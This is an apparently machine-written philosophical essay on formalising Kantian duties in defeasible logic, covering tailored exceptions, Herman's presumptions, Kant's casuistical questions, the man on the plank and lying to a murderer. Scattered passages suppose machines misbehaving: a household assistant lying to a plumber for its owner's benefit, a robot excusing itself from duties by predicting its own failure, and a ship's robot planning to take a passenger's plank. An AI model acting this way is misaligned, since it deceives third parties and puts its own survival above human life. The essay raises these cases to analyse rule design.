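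Leaving circumstances out of the maxim also makes some exceptions impossible to state. In the card game, the assistant may bluff to win when its owner knows the stakes, but not when it has hidden a stake from her. The act and the purpose are the same in both cases, so the designers would have to define bluffing with a hidden stake as a separate kind of act. That puts the circumstance back into the maxim as part of the act's description.

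### Tailored priorities

Somebody who wants an exception for John Doe can also leave the maxim unchanged and add a rule, ranked above p1, that people called John Doe may deceive. Defeasible logic accepts any ranking without cycles. If a system automatically prefers more specific rules, a narrow description is enough and he doesn't have to supply the ranking. Prioritised rules like these can be compiled into a single rule that gives the same results when all the facts are known, so any exception that could be tailored into the single rule's condition can also be created with priorities.

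Bagnoli gives two examples that show what is wrong with a tailored exception. A library fines everyone who fails to return books except Barbara, whose parent is a generous donor. A theatre usher lets Andrej in without the usual 30-dollar ticket because he is poor. Most people would object to the librarian's exception and approve of the usher's. The difference is that being poor bears on whether someone should have to pay for a ticket, while being a donor's child has nothing to do with whether someone should pay a library fine. Generality doesn't explain the difference, because the librarian's reason would apply to any donor's child just as the usher's would apply to any poor person. Both methods need this kind of judgement, one to decide what belongs in the rule's condition and the other to decide which rule ranks higher.

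Priorities do offer some protection if the people who set them are not the ones who benefit. An agent usually forms her maxim when she already wants something, but legislators or designers can fix a ranking before they know whom it will favour. This protection disappears if the machine can derive new rankings while it deliberates, as Horty's theory allows. Bagnoli has the opposite worry about Horty: reasoning may no longer be defeasible if fixed priority rules govern how reasons and defeaters relate. For a strict duty, though, designers want a fixed ranking. They could also require a stated reason for every ranking and have a program reject any reason that names an individual. The program would catch the exception for John Doe but accept the one for donors' children, because it names no individual.

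## Moral principles as rebuttable presumptions in deliberation

John Doe's maxim passes the universal law test because he has written his own name into it. One remedy, which Barbara Herman adopts in chapter 7 of *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), is to keep such details out of the test and judge exceptions by other means. Kahn sets out her argument in *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests* and then attacks it.

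### Generic maxims

Herman compares two readings of Kant's test. On the practical reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone followed the maxim. On the logical reading, it fails if a world where everyone follows it is inconceivable. Herman prefers the logical reading, although all very specific maxims pass it, including wrongful ones. She thinks this is harmless as long as people test only generic maxims.

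A generic maxim has the form "to do an act of this type for a reason of that type", such as "to make a lying promise from self-interest". It describes a pattern of justification that nobody need have acted on. If this maxim fails the test, people are not permitted to treat lying promises as a routine means to their own advantage. This creates a deliberative presumption against such promises, which only a different kind of reason can rebut. Herman recognises only two sources of motivation, self-interest and morality, so the rebutting reason must be moral.

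An agent facing a particular case then asks whether she has a moral reason good enough to rebut the presumption. To answer, she relies on the value of rational nature and no longer on the universal law test. John Doe's name never enters the generic maxim, and it gives him no moral reason for an exception.

Chapter 4, which Herman had published earlier as an article, reverses the two steps. It derives the general duties from the value of rational nature and uses the universal law test to decide the exceptions. Herman does not explain why she later changed the order, but the later order is safer against tailoring, because chapter 4 applies the test to the detailed maxims that pass too easily. Kahn asks why an agent should not rely on the value of rational nature throughout if the test is unreliable for some maxims.

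### A presumption with a bar on self-interest

Suppose Ann is selling her bicycle, and a buyer asks whether the frame has ever cracked. It has, but she could get another 200 dollars by lying. Now suppose she is hiding a refugee in her attic, and a militiaman asks whether anyone else is in the house.

In Horty's default logic, let A stand for "the answer would be a lie", G for "the lie would bring Ann money", R for "the lie would protect a refugee" and L for "Ann tells the lie". Four defaults cover both days:

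- *presumption*: A ⇒ ¬L
- *gain*: G ⇒ L
- *protect*: R ⇒ L
- *bar*: A ⇒ Out(*gain*)

*Protect* ranks above *presumption*. To make the case harder, let *gain* rank above *presumption* too, as if money mattered more than honesty.

| Case | Out of play | Defeated | What Ann ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie brings her money | *gain* | none | Not lie |
| The lie protects a refugee | *gain*, which had no role anyway | *presumption* | Lie |
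| The lie protects a refugee who is paying her | *gain* | *presumption* | Lie |

When Ann sells the bicycle, *bar* excludes *gain*, so the high rank of *gain* makes no difference, and the only proper scenario contains *presumption* and *bar*. Without *bar*, the theory would conclude that she ought to lie. When the militiaman calls, *protect* defeats *presumption* by outranking it, but the fact that she would be lying still counts against her answer.

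As Kahn states Herman's account, someone who wants to justify a lie must show that she is not guided only by self-interest and that her reasons outweigh the presumption against lying. Exclusion enforces the first condition, and defeat determines whether her reasons are weighty enough. The second condition makes sense only if the presumption also covers lies told for reasons other than self-interest. Otherwise, Ann's answer to the militiaman would have no presumption to rebut.

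The bar still allows the money to be a good reason to sell the bicycle, but it must cover more than the version above does. Suppose someone adds the default G ⇒ Out(*presumption*). This default doesn't support lying, so *bar* doesn't apply to it, but it excludes the presumption and leaves Ann free to lie for money. The designers must therefore bar self-interested defaults from supporting the lie, excluding the presumption, or lowering its rank.

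### How much strictness the bar provides

Ross's prima facie duties and Herman's presumptions can both give way to weightier considerations. They differ mainly in that Herman does not allow self-interest to rebut a presumption at all. Ross has limits too, which narrows the difference: only morally significant features can oppose a duty, and getting 200 dollars for a bicycle is hardly one. But whether an agent's own benefit counts for Ross depends on his list of duties, which includes self-improvement.

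Other reasons can defeat the presumption, but self-interest never can, so two million dollars would justify Ann's lie no better than $200. The designers can even make this bar on self-interest a background fact, A → Out(*gain*), which no later default can defeat. A duty treated as a background fact produced a contradiction as soon as somebody broke it, but the bar does not, because it restricts which reasons count and leaves open what Ann does.

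This is close to what Kant's footnote on exceptions requires of a perfect duty, but it matches exactly only if "self-interest" covers every inclination. Kant counts sympathy as an inclination, so Ann's fondness for the refugee would also have to be excluded as a reason for lying, leaving only her duty to help him.

The bar does not make duties strict against competing moral reasons. Suppose Ann is giving the whole price of the bicycle to a food bank. The extra 200 dollars is no longer for her, so only the ranking can stop her from lying to get it. Similarly, the debtor in Kant's lectures, who had to repay a rich creditor before helping a friend in distress, could withhold the repayment to help his friend if the designers ranked the friend's need high enough.

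The bar also depends on how people classify reasons. If Ann wants the 200 dollars for a language course, the money serves her interests, but it also helps her develop her talents, which Kant considers a duty. The bar will rarely apply to an agent who is good at finding duties behind her wants.

### What makes a maxim generic

Herman says that deceitful promising fails the logical test but that paternalistic deceitful promising passes. So there seems to be a presumption against deceitful promises, but none against a doctor's deceitful promise for her patient's good. Kahn finds this hard to accept, and compares it to a law that forbids driving at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone but permits it for an ambulance with its siren on. He objects that Herman hasn't explained what makes a maxim generic, not that the line between generic and specific maxims is blurred.

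The formal version answers part of this. A maxim that fails the test adds a default to the theory, but one that passes need not add anything. The doctor's promise is still deceitful, so it triggers the general presumption, which she has to rebut. She would avoid having to rebut it only if passing the test created a permission that outranked the presumption, like the permission ambulance drivers have.

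But the formal version also strengthens the rest of the objection, because the designers have to choose which maxims to test, and the bar makes a mistake more serious. Take the maxim of going to a café at a quiet hour for one's own pleasure. The practical reading might reject it, since the hour would not be quiet if everyone went. If the result were only a prima facie duty to stay away, a critic could argue that Ann's pleasure outweighed it. With the bar in place, her pleasure cannot count, and she may go at that hour only for a moral reason. Herman's preferred logical reading may well pass this maxim, but Kahn points out that she has no argument that the logical reading goes wrong *only* when maxims are too specific.

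Kahn raises a related objection in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*. He argues that Kant's test applies to a maxim as a particular person adopts it, because what she can will depends partly on what she believes. Someone who knows that perpetual motion is impossible cannot will a maxim of building a perpetual motion machine, but John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century natural philosopher, could. A generic maxim need not belong to anyone, so there may be nobody whose beliefs determine the test's result. The designers would have to stipulate those beliefs, as Olson stipulates the background facts in his logic of maxims.

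### Moral motives that are mistaken

Herman allows no presumption against acting for moral reasons. Kahn objects that an act's permissibility then depends less on what the agent does than on why. People can be wrong about what morality requires. For example, an inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls is not acting from self-interest. Kahn compares Herman's appeal to moral motives to adding "but only when morality allows it" to a maxim of skinning people and eating them alive. Anyone can add this proviso to any maxim, and it does not obviously make the maxim moral.

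The best reply is that even if the inquisitor's reason gets past the bar, it must still defeat the presumption against torture, and the designers can rank the reason below that presumption. They can also leave the reason out, since his belief in it does not make it one of the theory's defaults. What he does to the heretics then matters a great deal. This reply depends mostly on the second step of Herman's account, where the value of rational nature has to determine which moral reasons there are and how they rank.

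The encoding also leaves out Ann's reason for lying, which Herman wanted included. It checks only whether the lie would protect the refugee. If Ann is hiding him only for the rent, the theory still concludes that she ought to lie, although her actual maxim could not rebut the presumption. The designers could write her purpose into the premise of *protect*, but the theory would then no longer conclude that she ought to protect him when her motive is the rent.

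The designers of a household assistant have to decide whose interests to bar. If they bar only the agent's own interests, the assistant may lie to a plumber to save its owner 200 dollars, because the lie benefits someone else, although the same bar would not permit the owner to tell that lie herself. The designers would need to bar the interests of whoever the assistant is acting for, and presumably those of its manufacturer.

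### Duties to do something

Kant's test shows whether a maxim is permissible. If the maxim "to help nobody, from self-interest" fails, nobody may act on it, but Kahn sees no clear way to derive a duty to help from that result. Default logic makes this gap easy to miss, because a default against *not* helping is a default for helping. An encoding that uses this equivalence replaces a ban on a maxim with a ban on an omission. The two bans differ because a person could give up the maxim, have no policy about helping, and still never help anyone.

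In chapter 3 of her book, Herman argues that because never helping anyone is impermissible, we must adopt the contradictory maxim of sometimes helping some people. *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* rejects such arguments on the ground that the idea of a maxim's contradictory presupposes an objectionable realism about maxims.

Kahn derives the duty to help others without generic maxims. Human beings cannot rationally hope to be happy without other people's help, and they keep taking up projects that depend on it. Whenever Ann takes up such a project, she can will her maxim as a universal law only if she also wills to help others. If she never helps anyone, she has very probably acted on at least one impermissible maxim. Kahn compares an agent to someone walking through a garden of forking paths who wants to avoid going due south and carries a compass, which rules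 out some paths at each fork but doesn't determine which one to take.

A duty derived in this way is a generalisation about normal lives. It does not hold for the Little Prince, who lives alone and has nobody to help. An auditor could use it as grounds for suspicion about someone who never helps anyone, but it cannot serve as a default for concluding that Ann should help her neighbour this evening.

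### Herman's later account of duty

In *The Moral Habitat* (2021), Herman no longer relies on the test of generic maxims. According to Ameriks's review of the same title (2022), she denies that there is a "categorical imperative procedure" at all. She also holds that perfect duties can be strict and still have exceptions. On her view, the default rule is to keep promises and tell the truth, and exceptions must serve the value behind that rule, rational communication.

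If only the value of rational communication can justify an exception, the limit is much stricter than one that excludes only self-interest. Ann's extra 200 dollars for the food bank would be a moral reason, but it has nothing to do with communication, so it could not justify the lie. In Horty's logic, the exclusion rule would resemble Colin's promise to his wife, which excluded every reason except their son's interests. Someone would have to decide which lies serve rational communication, which is harder than recognising self-interest.

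Herman also gives up trying to derive duties from the categorical imperative. Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics*, quotes her complaint that such derivations are ad hoc and rely on the results they are supposed to produce. Herman compares the basic moral categories to Kant's categories of the understanding, which bring order to experience. Vaccarino Bremner replies that Kant's categories come with rules for applying them, so perhaps duties can be derived in a similar way.

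On Herman's new view, no duty makes full sense apart from the others. For instance, whether someone should take in a homeless person depends partly on whether the state has neglected a public responsibility to provide housing. If it has, she may do better to press for political change. If Herman is right, a designer could not write the default for beneficence without also representing the duties of public institutions.

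Herman's later account, in *Duty and Deontology* (2024), is stricter than the presumption in some areas. It describes a duty as a constraint on deliberation that excludes *options*. People begin deliberating about others' bodies knowing that some ways of using them are unavailable, however large the advantage. Horty's exclusion removes a reason, so another reason may still support the same act, whereas no reason, even a moral one, can restore an option that a duty has excluded.

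The same duty that protects the body also requires people to promote health, where it is looser and leaves them discretion. Herman calls these the perfect and imperfect *elements* of one duty and ultimately wants to abandon the division of duties into two kinds. She holds that an urgent imperfect element, such as protecting someone's privacy, can sometimes justify breaking a promise or not telling the truth, and that neither element always prevails. A designer who had written each perfect duty as a strict rule would have to divide the duties up again and decide how strict each part is.

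Herman also thinks a duty continues to direct an agent after the first decision. Suppose Ann wants to promise Ben something important, but there is a small chance that she will have to let him down for a good reason. The rules of promising do not forbid this. Herman says Ann should explain the risk, so that Ben can share responsibility for relying on her, and that the two may need to talk again as things develop. An assistant that evaluates its theory only once, when it makes the promise, does not account for these later conversations.

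### What remains of a defeated claim

Bagnoli considers someone who owes her friend the truth but is also obliged to protect the friend from some horrifying truths. This person rightly decides not to be frank, but may still feel bound by her duty of fidelity. Bagnoli concludes that an obligation keeps its importance even when another consideration defeats it. She thinks particularists such as Dancy overlook this because they equate a claim's authority with its prevailing in deliberation.

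Horty's logic preserves part of what Bagnoli wants, since the friend's defeated claim is still a reason. But neither account of "ought" still yields an obligation to tell the truth, and Bagnoli argues that analyzing obligation in terms of reasons leaves something out. A designer could add a rule that anyone who withholds the truth for this reason ought to tell it once her friend can bear it. This rule replaces the old obligation with a new one, though it may lead to the same conduct.

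Bagnoli defends a version of Kantian constructivism, the view that reasoning produces moral reasons rather than discovering them. On her account, any particular moral reason can in principle be defeated, but the requirement of universality cannot, because people need it to give one another reasons that both sides can accept. In a default theory, duties would then be defaults, and universality would be a strict requirement on which defaults and rankings the designers may adopt.

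She is also suspicious of default rules. Martha routinely returns borrowed books to their owners and has never met an exception. There may be none, or she may have been lucky, or she may have overlooked them. She can't tell from the default which is true, and relying on it may encourage her to follow habit or tradition without thinking. Bagnoli (2018), in *Defeaters and Practical Knowledge*, criticizes the view of Kantian reasoning as a procedure because it fails to separate reasoning by default from reasoning by principles. Herman's earlier presumption is less exposed to this criticism because the failed maxim explains why the presumption exists and gives Martha something to check, whereas Horty's theory includes the default without that explanation.

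Before any of this, the agent has to notice that her answer would be a lie. Vaccarino Bremner reports Dancy's objection that Kant's test cannot show which considerations are morally relevant, since it judges only maxims that somebody has already formulated. Herman's earlier book addresses this with criteria of moral salience, which help people pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Bagnoli replies that the test then constrains only people who already have a moral sensibility, and that an account of reason should not depend on empirical psychology in this way. She holds that deliberation is mostly a matter of describing the action, and that an agent who feels the need for an exception should describe the action again. The encoding of Ann's case starts after the action has been described, with A already among the facts.

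## Kant's casuistical questions and the right of necessity

Kant raised doubts about how to describe an action. In the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he follows his discussion of several ethical duties with short lists of "casuistical questions" about hard cases. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) reprints all eight lists, six of which belong to perfect duties to oneself, including the duties not to kill oneself and not to lie. If Kant would have answered any of these questions by allowing a suicide or a lie, then a perfect duty has an exception, and a strict rule misrepresents it.

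### Two kinds of question

A footnote in Kahn's *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests* divides Kant's casuistical questions into two kinds. Classification questions concern whether an act is of the forbidden type, for example whether someone who accepts the risk of a smallpox inoculation is committing suicide. Exception questions concern whether an act of that type is permissible in special circumstances, for example whether someone with rabies may kill himself.

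The table below applies this division to the lists on suicide and lying. Some of Kant's answers come from his lectures and private notes, where Yvonne Unna looked for them. Ramsauer counts answers to at least three of the five questions on suicide. Schuessler (2021), in *Kant, casuistry and casuistical questions*, finds an answer for every case except Frederick's.

| Case | Kind of question | Kant's answer |
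|---|---|---|
| Curtius leaps to certain death to save Rome. Is this "murdering oneself"? | Classification | Yes, and it is wrong |
| Seneca kills himself before an unjust death sentence, with Nero's permission | Exception | Wrong, though Kant sympathises |
| Frederick the Great carries poison into battle in case of capture | Exception | None known |
| A man with rabies kills himself so as not to harm others. "Did he do wrong?" | Exception | Yes |
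| A healthy person has a smallpox inoculation | Classification | Not permitted |
| A letter ends with "your obedient servant" | Classification | "No one is deceived by it" |
| A reader tells a touchy author what he expects to hear | Exception | None in the text |

The list on lying also contains questions of neither kind. A servant says that his master is not at home, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime. Kant asks who is guilty and answers that the servant is guilty too. Ramsauer takes the question to be about legal liability, although Kant asks it "in accordance with ethical principles". On either reading, the lie was wrong, and the only issue is what the liar must answer for.

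### Whether inoculation counts as self-killing

Inoculation in Kant's time used live smallpox virus and sometimes killed the patient. Kant compares the patient to a sailor, who also risks his life but "does not arouse the storm". The patient brings on the disease himself, though he does so in order to survive. These considerations give two constitutive rules, which say what counts as self-killing, alongside a strict prohibition:

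```
k1: self_killing →_O ¬act
v1: deadly_risk, own_doing ⇒_C self_killing
v2: deadly_risk, to_survive ⇒_C ¬self_killing
```

The sailor did not cause the storm, so v1 does not apply to him and nothing makes his voyage a case of self-killing. Both v1 and v2 apply to the patient, and the result depends on their ranking.

| Ranking | Is it self-killing? | May he have the inoculation? |
|---|---|---|
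| v1 > v2 | Yes | No |
| v2 > v1 | No | Yes, since no ban applies |
| None | The theory proves neither answer | Yes, since no ban applies |

Kant's notes support the first row. He thought a better chance of surviving smallpox was only an advantage, and that no advantage could outweigh the requirement not to endanger one's life. But someone who prefers the second row can accept k1 unchanged. The dispute is about what counts as self-killing, so it does not make the prohibition less strict.

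It can, however, make the prohibition narrower. Schuessler suggests that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be acting permissibly because somebody else threw it, whereas Curtius set off the deadly mechanism himself. Anyone who wants to excuse Curtius can draw another fine distinction and propose a rule that dying for one's country does not count as self-killing. With enough such rules, k1 would remain strict but forbid almost nothing. Schuessler thinks Kant's questions are meant to guard against this by teaching pupils not to redescribe a lie as mere pretence or a suicide as a sacrifice.

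The third row shows how easily such redescriptions can succeed in defeasible logic. One rule in the agent's favour is enough to lift the ban, provided no rule outranks it. This resembles probabilism, a doctrine of early modern Catholic casuists that let people act on an opinion less likely to be correct if a serious authority had defended it. According to notes from his lectures, Kant called probabilist casuistry a way of cheating conscience. Designers who share his view should rank v1 above any rule that would narrow it, until they have a good reason to reverse the order.

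### Whether the man with rabies did wrong

Nobody disputes that the man with rabies killed himself, so self_killing is a fact. An exception for him could take the form of a defeater, which blocks a duty without creating the opposite one:

```
d1: endangers_others ⇝_O act
```

If k1 is a strict rule, d1 has no effect, because a definitely proved obligation cannot be defeated. To exempt the man, the designers must either make k1 defeasible and not rank it above d1, or write his circumstances into k1's condition. Either way, they give up the strict rule that nobody may kill himself. Granting an exception therefore conflicts with keeping a rule strict in a way that answering a classification question does not.

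The two kinds of question can still interact. Suppose the designers rank v1 above v2, so that inoculation counts as self-killing. Since v1 is defeasible, the resulting ban is defeasible too, and a defeater that permits inoculation during an epidemic would block the ban even though k1 is strict. To prevent this, the designers can settle the classification first and enter the result as a fact. This fits Schuessler's account of how Kant applies perfect duties, in which the agent only has to ask whether a case falls under a concept and does not weigh reasons for and against the duty.

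Frederick's case shows another way to get an exception. As Ramsauer points out, Frederick could comply with both the duty not to kill himself and the duty not to agree to terms that harm the state. The duties conflict only if he assumes that his captors could make him give in. A machine that treated predictions of its own failures as facts could excuse itself from many duties in this way.

### Whether Kant expected exceptions

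Kahn takes the questions as evidence that Kant expected exceptions to his general duties, and other passages offer some support. In *The Science of Right*, an older English translation of the first half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant contrasts the exactness of law with the doctrine of virtue, which has to leave some room for exceptions. One of his questions about lust asks whether a "permissive law" of reason might allow something in itself not permitted, to prevent a greater violation. Martin Brecher reports that scholars long took Kant's permissive laws in politics and law to permit what is otherwise forbidden. So Kant had the idea of such an exception and was prepared to raise it about a perfect duty.

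But raising the question does not commit Kant to allowing the exception. The remark about virtue does not specify which duties have exceptions, and Kant ties latitude to imperfect duties when he introduces casuistry. Kahn also cites lecture notes in which Kant permits some kinds of falsehood, but these need not be lies, just as ending a letter with "your obedient servant" need not be a lie.

Schuessler argues that Kant's casuistical questions are classroom exercises and that, for perfect duties, the right answer is always that there are no exceptions. Kant recommends asking children such questions to test their understanding. In his sample lesson, a teacher describes a subtle lie that would harm nobody and greatly benefit the pupil or a friend, and the pupil answers that he ought not to tell it, however great the benefit. In his lectures on education, Kant asks whether one may lie in an emergency,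 or put off repaying a debt to relieve great suffering, and answers no to both.

Ramsauer doubts that the questions test basic knowledge, because senior Kant scholars still disagree about the answers. Ramsauer thinks the questions matter because they bring out difficulties, and that Kant could leave some of them open. Several show how a wish can pass for a good reason, as when a reader flatters an author mainly to avoid an awkward moment. Seeing this helps people resist what Kant calls a natural dialectic, the tendency to argue against strict duties until they suit our inclinations.

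Schuessler's view is better supported for suicide and lying, where none of the recorded answers grants an exception. Even the case that Schuessler finds most awkward does not provide one. Kant seems willing to tolerate wine at a dinner party, but he asks about drinking "bordering on intoxication", which raises the question of how much wine is too much. Scholars may disagree about the answers partly because many would like Kant to be less strict. The main weakness in the evidence is that much of it comes from unpublished material. Oggionni (2017), in *Kantische Antworten auf Kants kasuistische Fragen*, examines whether anyone can identify Kant's own answers at all, and Schuessler concedes that the link between Kant's questions and his remarks elsewhere is uncertain.

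If Ramsauer is right, designers face a practical difficulty, because defeasible logic has no good way to leave a question open. If they make k1 defeasible, add d1 and leave the two unranked, the ban lapses, and a machine that treats whatever is not forbidden as permitted will go ahead. The designers would need a further rule requiring it to stop and ask someone, much as the robot arm that Waldner and colleagues simulated stops when its rules conflict.

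### The man on the plank

The supposed right of necessity is a right to kill a harmless person in order to save one's own life. Kant discusses it in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:235–236), using the case of a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank. His argument runs as follows:

1. The other man has attacked nobody, so this is not self-defence.
2. The worst that a criminal law could threaten is death.
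3. Death by a court's sentence is uncertain, while drowning is certain. The threat cannot overcome the man's fear, so the law would fail to have its intended effect.
4. No criminal law can therefore impose the death penalty for this act.
5. The act is exempt from punishment (*impunibile*), but it is not free of blame (*inculpabile*).

Kant accuses jurists of confusing the last two ideas. They infer from the man's impunity that he acted lawfully, but Kant holds that no necessity can make a wrong lawful. In *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, Messner-Kreuzbauer (2024) reads the passage as an objection to any legal entitlement to act in necessity.

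Formalizing Kant's view requires three rules and a ranking. "Harmless" means the other man threatens nobody. The premise O¬push is met when the theory proves that there is a duty not to push him.

```
n1: harmless →_O ¬push
n2: O¬push, pushed ⇒_O punish
n3: necessity ⇒_O ¬punish
n3 > n2
```

The theory definitely proves that the man ought not to push. Once he has pushed, n2 applies, but n3 defeats it, so the court ought not to punish him. The prohibition still holds, and he has still violated it. A defeater in place of n3 would be too weak, because it would only remove the court's duty to punish and leave the court free to punish him.

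The jurists' view needs a permission, and a weaker version of the first rule:

```
n1*: harmless ⇒_O ¬push
n2:  O¬push, pushed ⇒_O punish
n4:  necessity ⇒_P push
n4 > n1*
```

Now n4 defeats the prohibition itself. The court has no duty to punish, but only because the man has done nothing wrong, which leaves rule n2 without a premise. The first rule has to be defeasible here, since no permission could defeat n1. Necessity therefore counts against strict duties only on the view that Kant rejects.

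This weakens one of Kahn's arguments about lying. Kahn notes that the borrower in the *Groundwork* is in *Geldnot*, or financial distress, and suggests that the borrower sees his situation as a case of necessity to which the usual laws do not apply. If his plea is like that of the man on the plank, it could at most spare him a penalty, and the false promise would still be wrong.

Kant's view has its own difficulty with punishment. He writes elsewhere that every murderer must suffer death, and that punishing a criminal respects him as the author of his act. Campbell (2024) argues in *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse* that this creates a dilemma. If the court spares the man on the plank, it seems to deny that he is responsible, but if it punishes him, it ignores the circumstances that Kant says should exempt him. In the logic, Kant's remark about murderers suggests that n2 is a strict rule.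 But a strict n2 would make n3 useless, because the man's duty and his breach of it are both certain.

Campbell resolves the dilemma with Onora O'Neill's requirement that people must be able to follow a law, which gives a reason to rank n3 above a defeasible n2. Mertens (2017) reports in *Emergencies and criminal law* that Kant also allows a sovereign to grant clemency by decree when a crime involves a great many murderers, and that he treats this as a case of necessity too. Clemency spares the murderers the penalty but does not make their murders permissible.

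### A machine in the same position

Suppose a ship's robot is sinking and can stay afloat only by pushing a passenger off a plank. Before acting, a robot with Kant's rules concludes that it ought not to push. If it pushes anyway, it concludes that it has violated a duty and that nobody ought to punish it. The designers could add a contrary-to-duty rule requiring it to report what it did. A robot with the jurists' rules concludes that it may push, and afterwards that it did nothing wrong. It could also rely on this permission in advance, for example by going to sea without a float because it expects to be able to take a passenger's plank.

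Kant's rules produce this difference only if the robot keeps duties separate from penalties. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* (2026) makes a related point about Kant's philosophy of law. For someone who looks only at punishments, breaking the law is merely imprudent, and an ethical foundation is needed to make it properly illegal. A robot that learned its duties from the penalties it incurred would find no penalty for pushing and treat pushing as permitted, whichever set of rules its designers intended.

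It is also doubtful that Kant's exemption should cover a robot. The man on the plank escapes punishment because no threat could outweigh his fear of drowning, and a robot may have no such fear. If the designers tried to capture Kant's reason by replacing "necessity" in n3 with "no threat could have deterred the agent", a robot that no threat ever deters would be exempt from punishment for everything it did. The rule must therefore also require that the agent's life was in danger.

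## The duty not to lie and dealing with wrongdoers

The man who drowns in Kant's shipwreck case has threatened nobody, whereas a murderer looking for his victim is a threat. Many people who agree with Kant about the plank think that one may lie to the murderer. Kant (1797) denies this in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He was replying to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had attributed to a German philosopher the view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant answers that if the householder cannot avoid saying yes or no, he must answer truthfully, whatever harm follows.

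Kant's argument belongs to his philosophy of law. The householder does the murderer no wrong by lying, but he wrongs humanity in general, because a lie damages the source of all rights. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, explains that for Kant public rights come from the united will of the people, and people cannot form a united will if they are entitled to say one thing and mean another. Kant also holds the liar responsible for harm he did not foresee. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, not knowing that the friend has just slipped away, and the murderer meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant holds the householder responsible for the death because, if he had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

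Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls the legal argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. But rejecting this argument does not refute Kant's strict view. In his lectures of the 1770s, Kant allowed untrue statements in some extreme cases, but by the 1790s he considered truthfulness an absolute duty to oneself because he thought untruthfulness corrupts the person who practises it.

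The example is much older than Kant's essay. In the *Introduction* to his book on the essay, Timmermann (2025) finds it in Augustine, who advised the householder to say that he knew where the man was but would never point him out. Kant rules out such answers by stipulating that the householder can only answer yes or no. Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English critic, thought one could lie to the murderer because of "a previous obligation not to betray a man to a murderer".

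### Korsgaard's two formulas

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's theory gives two different answers. On her practical reading of the universal law test, most lies fail because they work only while people generally tell the truth. But a murderer who asks questions at a house must assume that the householder does not know what he intends. Even if everyone lied to murderers and everyone knew this, he would still expect a truthful answer, because he thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary caller. The lie would therefore still work, so its maxim passes the test.

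The Formula of Humanity, another of Kant's statements of the moral law, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to forbid any act to which the other person could not possibly assent, whether or not he would mind it. Suppose Karli falsely promises to repay a loan, and Jan sees through her but gives her the money anyway. Jan has made her a gift while pretending to accept a promise. He can't accept the false promise, because it works only on somebody who doesn't know it is false. Every lie, including the lie to the murderer, fails this test.

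Korsgaard combines Kant's Formula of Universal Law and Formula of Humanity in a two-level theory, modelled on John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. The Formula of Universal Law applies in all circumstances. People should also live up to the Formula of Humanity in ordinary life, but when trying to do so would make someone a tool of evil, she may depart from it and treat it as a goal to work towards. Korsgaard compares this to Kant's laws of war, which let a nation fight but keep peace as the goal that guides how it fights.

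Korsgaard doesn't want very bad consequences alone to justify departing from the ideal, because slightly bad ones might then justify it too. The ideal also helps people choose between departures. She thinks that if the householder can push the murderer off the porch without seriously hurting him, this is better than lying, because a lie interferes more directly with the murderer's reason.

So far the argument shows only that the householder *may* lie. Korsgaard gives two reasons why he should: the duty to help others, and self-respect, which forbids him to let someone else use his honesty for an evil purpose. Neither reason applies in her example of a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give money to. The philanthropist also conceals his purpose, so the universal law test permits someone who has found him out to lie to him for the money. Korsgaard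 accepts this result, but thinks it is better to tell him that one knows what he is doing.

### Whether the lie would still work

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the universal law formula forbids the lie too. If everyone lies to murderers, the murderer, knowing that he is one, can infer that the householder will lie to him, whatever the householder seems to know about him. Korsgaard's argument works only for a different maxim, "lie to people you *believe* are murderers".

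Pruss argues that maxims normally concern the facts, not the agent's beliefs about them. A rich woman who wants to fund good scientists would want a friend to tell her if the man she is about to pay is a quack. Her maxim must therefore be to help good scientists, not to help people she takes for good scientists. Similarly, the householder would want to know if his caller was harmless.

This leads to a strange imagined world in which people lie even to murderers they have no reason to suspect. Pruss accepts this, because Kant asks us to imagine the maxim as a law of nature, and such a law could make people lie without intending to follow the maxim. Korsgaard gives a partial answer in a footnote, where the householder's policy is to say whatever will conceal the truth. That need not be the opposite of the truth, so a murderer who knows the policy learns nothing from the reply. But the lie was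 meant to send him away, and he could still search the house.

The choice between facts and beliefs also matters when the liar is mistaken. Suppose a household assistant lies to a caller it mistakes for a murderer, who is actually the friend's worried brother. An auditor who knows all the facts will find a violation if the exception to the assistant's duty not to lie reads "unless the caller is a murderer", but not if it reads "unless the assistant believes that the caller is a murderer".

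Timmermann asks why lying should be permitted only if the murderer conceals his purpose. In the eighteenth-century versions of the story, the pursuer usually arrives with his sword drawn, and it would be odd if people could lie to devious murderers but not to honest ones. Korsgaard agrees that her argument from universal law does not cover a murderer who announces himself. She thinks the householder should then refuse to answer, and may lie if the murderer uses force to get an answer, since the lie is then a form of self-defence. Allowing this lie raises a difficulty for her two-level theory. If everyone lied to murderers who announced themselves, no such murderer would believe them, so the maxim would seem to fail the universal law test, which she says nobody may violate even when dealing with evil.

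### Practices that a wrongdoer has corrupted

Schapiro (2006), in *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances*, also wants to make Kant's ethics more flexible. She holds that actions can be right or wrong in themselves, but that bad circumstances can corrupt them. On her account, another person's conduct can corrupt a practice so badly that following its rules loses its point. As a rough comparison, if one chess player keeps removing pieces while the other looks away, the second player can go on making legal moves, but there is no longer much point. Telling people the truth normally respects their ability to think and decide for themselves. But the murderer is using the conversation to find someone to kill, so a truthful answer follows the rule of honesty without serving its purpose.

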